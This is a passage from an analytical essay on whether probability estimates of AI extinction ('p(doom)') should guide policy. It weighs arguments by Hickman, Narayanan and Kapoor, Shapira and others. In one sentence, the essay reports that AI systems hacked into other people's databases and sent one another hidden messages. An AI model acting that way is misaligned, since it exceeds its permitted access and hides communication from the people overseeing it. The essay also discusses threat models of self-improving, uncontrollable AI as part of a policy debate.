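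Someone who gives an event a 1% chance can plan to multiply their risk estimate by at most 100 if the event happens, and by the full 100 only if they think there is no risk if it doesn't. Hickman probably mistyped one of the figures, since correcting either one gives the tenfold rise she describes.

The mistake supports Hickman's argument. If she had written that the sceptic would become "much more worried", nobody could have found the contradiction. Numbers make such errors possible to find, but people can still miss them. She thanked three people for their feedback on the post, and a commenter noticed a repeated paragraph but did not mention the arithmetic. Correcting the numbers also doesn't show whether the risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, because both versions are coherent.

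Hickman's second argument is that changes in an estimate are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor object that repeating the XPT might give different numbers. Hickman calls this "a feature, not a bug", and cites the Metaculus forecasts that rose before Russia invaded Ukraine. This is a good answer if the numbers change because of new evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the numbers might change if the questions were worded differently, and a change of that kind gives no information about AI.

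Liam Robins's estimates show both the value and the weakness of tracking changes. He put his p(doom) at 3.38% in June 2025, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins 2026) explains why it rose. The odds increased about sixfold, so he treated what he had learned in a year as about six times as likely if AI is going to cause doom as if it isn't. He revised, among other premises, the idea that more intelligent systems will also be morally better, because AI systems had become more capable yet had hacked into other people's databases and sent one another hidden messages, while admitting that such actions were wrong. He called this evidence fairly weak and said his general views on morality had also shifted. Because he gave his reasons, readers can discount the part of the increase that has little to do with AI. They can also ignore the decimals, which are far more precise than his evidence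 justifies.

Hickman's third argument is that forecasts show who keeps being wrong. She writes that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, perhaps others shouldn't trust them when they say AI is all hype. That is sensible advice about AI progress, but it helps much less with extinction, since accuracy on the XPT's early questions was unrelated to participants' views on long-run risk.

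She also asks Narayanan and Kapoor for numbers of their own, including how much they think restrictions would raise the risk and what "range of possible estimates" they want policies to suit. These are fair questions, because a policy that works for risks between 0.01% and 1% may be quite wrong for a risk of 20%.

But Hickman says forecasting helps policymakers mostly by identifying the events that might precede a catastrophe, and that the details of people's p(doom) figures matter less. In a comment under her essay, she doubted that single-number forecasts express people's models of the world very well. Narayanan and Kapoor already welcome forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest.

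### Shapira's reply

The podcaster Liron Shapira replied earlier and more harshly, saying in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument showed "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". This complaint misses their objection, because they accept in principle that one-off events can have probabilities. It would be relevant against someone who denies that, and Chugg and Masrani, whom Shapira debated in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, come much closer to doing so.

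Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%, later took a position on policy that is closer to theirs. Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, debated Robins in 2025 and discussed policies that make sense at every level of p(doom). If such policies exist, governments can adopt them without deciding whose number is right. (As the title says, Robins's own estimate doubled by the end of the conversation. He may have heard good arguments, but a government could hardly base a law on a number that moves so easily.)

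### Do forecasts improve decisions?

An estimate is useful to a government only if it leads to better decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even well-founded estimates do. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. They would prefer people to say plainly that they are worried, as the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk did, though Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with that statement.

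A second problem is that p(doom) doesn't measure the effect of any policy. Another comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives an example. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the chance of extinction might be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk without a mission. AI has no clear equivalent of that baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

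Forecasters can estimate the risk from AI with and without a particular law, even if the comparison is hard to score, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk. But a single p(doom) can't replace that comparison. If a law would lower the risk from 3% to 2.9%, a minister who knows only the 3% figure can't tell whether the law is worth having.

Some people who take AI risk seriously also doubt that talk of probabilities has achieved much. One is the economist Noah Smith, whose own p(doom) had recently jumped when he appeared on Shapira's podcast. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot*, Smith described Shapira's record of getting governments to adopt AI safety policies as "nil", and blamed him for addressing officials as if they were members of an online forum for rationalists. This criticism of how campaigners communicate doesn't show that the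 estimates are wrong, but it does count against the hope that officials will act once they hear a large enough number.

Critics within the effective altruism movement have also complained that links to online betting and reliance on AI are hurting forecasting. Forecasting researchers reply that they are working with institutions on narrower questions, such as how AI changes the risk of biological attacks and which safeguards would help. Superforecasters and specialists have so far agreed fairly well on these questions, so a government would have less trouble choosing whom to believe. There still seems to be no documented case of an extinction estimate leading a government to a better decision about AI.

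### How Narayanan and Kapoor's position has developed

In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", but they introduce a new category, speculative risks, whose true chance might be zero and where further research could find out. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The real chance was always either 0% or 100%, and more observations settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which depends on how the future unfolds, so more research would probably not settle it. They put catastrophe from misaligned AI, which acts against its developers' or users' intentions, in the same category as the asteroid.

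Asteroid 2024 YR4 is an odd example to use in arguing that governments should ignore such probabilities, since a 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching it. If a risk is speculative, research on it may be worth funding, but the risk is not necessarily small. Astronomers could also expect to know years in advance whether YR4 would hit Earth, while nobody knows whether research on AI will provide an answer in time.

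The essay replaces cost-benefit calculation with a rule that policies should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. Many of the measures they recommend clearly meet this rule, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports. But they also recommend promoting open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want governments to do this cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible if there will be time to react, but it is hard to recommend without assuming that an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely soon.

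Their critics reject that assumption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and will become so powerful that arguments about what it can't do will be irrelevant. If so, a policy of changing course later could fail because the change would come too late. The disagreement about probabilities therefore reappears in the disagreement about how to prepare.

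By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had suggested that AI might be abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments need a stronger justification the more they act before there is evidence of harm, restrict people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They describe US export controls on AI chips as a modest intervention, and say reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line.

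This is more flexible than their 2024 advice that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and easier to apply than a rule against any restriction that reasonable people could reject. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures how far they would go, for example whether they would require government approval for every new model. Their own case now relies partly on a number that people can check. They say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so restrictions would give only a few months to prepare. If the gap grew to several years, their argument against restrictions would clearly be much weaker.
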